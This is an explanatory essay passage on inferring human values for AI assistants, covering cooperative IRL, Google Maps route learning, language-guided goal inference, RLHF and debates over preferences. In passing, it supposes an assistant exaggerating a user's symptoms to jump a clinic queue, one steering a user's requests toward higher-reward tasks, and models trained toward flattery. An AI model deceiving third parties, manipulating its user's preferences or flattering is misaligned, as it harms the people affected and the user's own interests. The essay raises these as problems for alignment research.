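Cooperative IRL describes this situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both act in the same environment and receive the human's reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes her preferences. She knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over its possible values. Both do better if the robot learns θ, so they have a reason to communicate even though the rules don't require it.

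One of the researchers' examples involves office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples:

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
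|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If she were working alone, she would make two staples. With the robot watching, she makes one of each, which gives up 0.02 units to avoid misleading it and gains more than 4. In general, making staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. If she were working alone, she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

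The researchers also tested teaching on a larger scale. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and then the robot took over from a random starting point. An expert who just maximised her reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher also visited the other good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after watching the teacher, even though it used ordinary maximum entropy IRL and did not know she was teaching. It learned best when it expected her to be fairly reliable but not perfect, because someone who always chooses perfectly reveals less.

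The simulated teacher knew how the robot learned, which most people don't. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that people may find it easier to do a complicated task well than to work out how best to teach it to a robot. Still, people seem to have some talent for teaching. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes research in which IRL algorithms did better when people deliberately demonstrated a task than when they just did it.

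Finding the best strategy for both players also takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation exponentially and removed the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. In the larger problems this method could solve, the human still taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

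People who know that a machine is watching may change their behaviour for reasons other than teaching it. In the game, the woman gains nothing by deceiving the robot, since a robot that is wrong about what she wants will serve her worse. But an office worker may not want her employer's assistant to learn how little she enjoys meetings. If she pretends to enjoy them, an assistant that assumes she is teaching it her preferences will conclude that she likes meetings more than she does.

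### Recommending routes

Navigation apps are a much simpler case, because a driver rarely thinks about what the app will learn from her. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) describes a project that applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published real-world use of IRL.

The researchers inferred rewards instead of copying drivers because a copied policy would have to cover every combination of place and destination. A reward function has to describe each stretch of road only once, and a standard search algorithm can then find the best route to any destination.

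Their planning model is a compromise between two older ones. It assumes the driver follows the softmax rule for the next ten steps, taking all possible routes over that distance into account, and then takes the single best route. The model trained 70 per cent faster than the usual maximum entropy method and matched slightly more routes. The researchers suggest that people may plan similarly, carefully at first and roughly beyond that.

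To test the result, they counted how often the recommended route was exactly the one a traveller had taken. They had data for mopeds and scooters in only some places, so they tested those in a set of nine cities:

| Recommended route | Cars, worldwide | Cars, nine cities | Mopeds and scooters, nine cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest, with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
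| Best under the inferred rewards | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The project's reported improvements of 16 and 24 per cent are relative to the second row. In absolute terms, the inferred rewards matched about 7 more car trips in every 100 worldwide. This is a large gain for a mature product, although half of all trips still differed from the recommended route at some point.

More than half of the gain for cars in the nine cities came from giving each stretch of road its own number (hence the 360 million parameters), on top of a neural network that scored roads by features such as speed limit and surface. Some of these numbers have little to do with what anyone values. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large reward for going through the gate. This reward compensates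 for the map's error, so it would be wrong if someone corrected the map without retraining the model.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model learns some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want. The trips also came from people using the app to navigate. Many probably followed its directions, in which case a match between the model's route and the traveller's partly measures agreement with the app's older recommendations.

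### Combining actions with words

People don't usually leave an assistant to work everything out from their movements. They say what they want, often vaguely, and expect their actions to make the rest clear. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that uses both kinds of evidence. In simplified form, it calculates

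P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

The middle term on the right comes from the softmax rule, as usual. For the last term, the assistant assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and that she mentions a few of its important steps. A language model then estimates the probability that someone would describe those steps in the words she used.

Suppose a player in a puzzle game asks an AI assistant for "the red key" when there are three red keys. The assistant initially considers it equally likely that she wants the yellow gem or the blue one. Her steps so far are three times as likely if she wants the yellow gem as if she wants the blue one, and her request is twice as likely. Together, these give odds of six to one, or a probability of 0.86, that she wants the yellow gem, so the assistant brings the red key that opens the way to it.

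The person's plan includes actions for the assistant, which can mislead the assistant about what she wants. If it has stood still so far, it might take its inaction as part of her plan and conclude that she wants something she can get without help. The researchers avoid this by counting only her actions as evidence, since the assistant's actions come from a different plan.

They tested the assistant on 30 puzzles with four gems and on 25 problems in a simulated home. For example, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives, and the assistant has to realise that she needs three of each. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the person's true goal:

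| Evidence or method | Puzzles | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 | 0.29 | not tested |
| 100 human participants | 0.67 | not tested |

A perfect score was impossible, because some problems fit more than one goal. In the puzzles, 97 per cent of the assistant's choices were the best available help, compared with 83 per cent of the human participants' choices. With the other methods, the person took between 1.26 and 1.68 times as long to reach her goal. The comparison with GPT-4V is out of date, since language models have improved greatly, but that doesn't affect the gap between the first three rows.

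The assistant could also help without knowing the player's goal. In one puzzle, the player asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. It chooses the one that leads to both of the gems she might want, because that choice has the lowest expected cost.

These results come from small worlds in which the assistant could list every goal, and the people it helped were simulated and planned much as it expected. The assistant also couldn't ask questions, an ability Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to add. This ability matters for Russell's proposal because an assistant that can only guess benefits less from knowing that it is uncertain.

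### Training language models on comparisons

Language models learn from human choices on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They assume that people choose between the answers by the softmax rule, as the woman did between two cafés. The developers train a neural network to find the rewards that best explain the choices, then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward network but makes the same assumption about how people choose.

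Inferring values from a person's choices between two complete answers is easier in one respect than inferring them from everyday behaviour. There is no long-term plan to work out and no discount factor to get wrong. If β is known, the choices leave only one number undetermined for each question.

But the person choosing is usually a paid annotator who didn't ask the question, won't use the answer and gives up nothing by picking one answer over another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators mostly judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness. Their choices are evidence of how they understand that standard, which may differ from what they or the users want.

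Combining many annotators' choices causes another problem. If 80 out of 100 choose answer A over answer B, the softmax rule gives A a lead of 1.39 units with β = 1. The 80 may have found A slightly funnier, while the other 20 found it degrading. The rule treats disagreement between people as randomness in one person's choices, and strong feelings count no more than weak ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that combining choices this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that uses only each person's ranking of the options.

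Users' own choices might not be a better guide. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that people may prefer flattery over the truth, or a quick answer over real understanding. A company that trained its model on users' ratings could end up with one that people like but that does them little good.

Developers could instead use IRL on demonstrations. Someone writes a good answer, and the method looks for rewards that score it higher than the answers the language model would otherwise produce. This is still much less common than training on comparisons, which *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes as part of the dominant technical approach.

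Some evidence suggests that demonstrations can work well. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, collected demonstrations for seven categories of harm and used IRL to train a separate reward model for each. They balanced the categories because existing safety data contain many common hazards and few rare ones. They trained language models on these rewards, adjusting the rewards for the difficulty of each task. The resulting models were safer than those produced by all the other methods they compared, and remained useful. However, safety is a fairly narrow target, and demonstrating a good answer to a dangerous request is no closer to everyday behaviour than comparing answers is.

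### Whose welfare the assistant should count

An assistant that has inferred how much its user cares about other people still needs to decide whether to care about them to the same degree. Suppose Ana has a sore knee and her assistant is arranging an appointment at a clinic. A stranger in greater pain is behind her in the queue. The assistant has inferred that Ana's λ for strangers is 0.1, roughly the nine-to-one ratio between oneself and a stranger from the experiment with random payoffs. With made-up numbers, its options are:

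| The assistant | Ana gets | The stranger gets | Value with Ana's λ | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates her symptoms so that she goes first | 10 | 0 | **10.0** | 10 |
| Describes them honestly and keeps her place | 8 | 4 | 8.4 | 12 |
| Gives her place to the stranger | 3 | 12 | 4.2 | **15** |

An assistant that copies Ana's weight will exaggerate, as it would for any λ below 0.5. One that weighs everyone equally will give her place away. One that follows a rule most patients and clinics could accept, such as describing symptoms honestly and keeping your place in the queue, will choose the second option.

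An assistant that copies the weight Ana gives to other people would be loyal to her, which is attractive. But Russell rejects assistants that consider only their owner's preferences, because if the owner cares nothing for other people, the assistant will ignore their interests too. Robin Hanson, in *Russell’s Human Compatible*, thinks this is too strict and sees no reason to forbid machines that serve only their owners. People already hire lawyers and estate agents to take their side. That seems to work because laws and professional rules limit what these agents may do for a client, which suggests that AI assistants could also be loyal within agreed limits.

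An assistant that copies Ana's inferred values may not even be loyal to her. Ana might never lie to a receptionist, however little she cares about the next patient. If the observer's model contains only payoffs and λ, it cannot represent her honesty, and the assistant will do things in her name that she would refuse to do.

The case for a weighted sum often rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the AI's, satisfy the consistency conditions of expected utility theory, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The AI must then rank outcomes by

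U = w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + … + wₙ × Uₙ

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is a fixed weight. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued for equal ones, on the grounds that someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should give each possibility the same probability.

Inverse planning can't supply everything this formula needs. Doubling all of Ana's utilities and halving her β would leave her choices unchanged, so we can't tell from her choices whether her 10 units are as large as the stranger's. Somebody has to decide how to compare them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that maximising everyone's combined preferences would be impossibly hard to compute. They also argue that no developer has a commercial reason to build such a machine, which makes sense because few people would pay for an assistant that gives away their appointments.

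A high total reward can also hide a bad outcome for someone. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, gave artificial agents various kinds of concern for one another in games where somebody has to do unrewarded work, such as cleaning a river so that apples will grow. The setups with the highest total reward often left one agent with almost nothing. In a game where some agents had to pull a lever so that others could escape, the researchers got the agents to share the job by having each one keep a record of who had earned more in earlier rounds. Each agent estimated the others' rewards as what it would have earned in their place. These estimates are accurate only if all the agents want the same things.

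Whatever weights an assistant uses, it also needs to be right about what people want to help them. In the simulated kitchen, putting more weight on a badly estimated reward didn't help the other chef.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected by each kind of AI system should negotiate the rules it follows. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, for example, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others. Such rules require less computation than adding up everyone's preferences, and they can benefit people who disagree about almost everything else.

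The difficulty is getting people to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using rules that people would accept, but observers will disagree about what those rules are. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a minimum standard that no AI system may violate, with room for different values above it. By the paper's own account, this would rule out a vast array of preferences that people actually have. An observer could not derive such a standard from behaviour alone, since behaviour also reflects the preferences the standard is meant to exclude.

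### Whether preferences are the right target

The clinic example involves a conflict between two people, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even for an assistant that affects only its user. Many researchers take the opposite view, though mostly implicitly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most of them never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

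Part of the argument is that a preference doesn't contain the reasons behind it. If Ana prefers one film to another, she may have found it funnier, or her cousin may have directed it. These reasons lead to different predictions about what she will enjoy next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people build their preferences as they go along, by judging options against values such as beauty or honesty and then weighing those judgements against each other.

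Sometimes people can't weigh one option against another. Someone might have to choose between poverty in a democracy and a comfortable life in a country without political freedom. She may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. Adding $100 to one option can show the difference. If the two were exactly equal, the money would decide it, but she will probably be as torn as before. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. An assistant that relied on it might steer her towards one country because of the extra $100.

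Preferences also change, and an assistant can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that has shaped them. A system may even have an incentive to shape them. Suppose an assistant earns 9 units of reward for summarising the news and 5 for helping with a difficult letter, and tries to maximise its total over all requests. It gains 4 units if it persuades its user to ask for a news summary instead of help with the letter.

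Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose guiding AI systems by the ideal of a good assistant instead of by preferences. Such an assistant stays unsure about what its user wants, informs her about hard choices without making them for her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. They think RLHF already moves toward this ideal, because annotators judge answers by similar standards, even if developers describe the result as learning human preferences.

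A defender of Russell could reply that the objection assumes too narrow an idea of preferences. According to *You can’t fetch the coffee if you’re dead*, Russell means preferences between entire lives, not just between things like fruit. Someone who imagined both lives in full might well prefer the one in which the assistant helped with the letter. This reply answers several of the examples, but it makes people's choices much weaker evidence of their preferences, since an observer never sees anyone choose between two complete lives.

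Another reply is that an assistant should aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works when someone is mistaken about the facts or still finding out what she likes. It doesn't help when her values themselves change, for example when she takes up a new way of life, because her old and new values may be equally well informed.

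Agreed standards have some of the same problems as preferences. Developers have to learn what people mean by "helpful" or "harmless" from their judgements, which can be biased or inconsistent, and they usually do so with the same softmax rule. Standards also change, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that RLHF data are fixed, so a model keeps following the judgements people made when developers collected the data.

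The two sides are closer in practice than the title *Beyond Preferences* suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not object to learning a reward function for a limited task such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort or quality against price. The Google Maps project is one such case. They also expect a general assistant to infer what each user wants, and they suggest extending inverse planning to infer the values behind a choice and how the person weighed them. Because choices alone may reveal too little about those values, they would use language models to supply the meaning of words such as "honest" and "helpful".

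Their disagreement with Russell is mainly about what an assistant should do with the results. With inverse planning, Beth's assistant might infer that she takes the long way to the café to avoid the doughnuts. Whether it should then hide the doughnut shop on her map is a separate question, which it could ask her.
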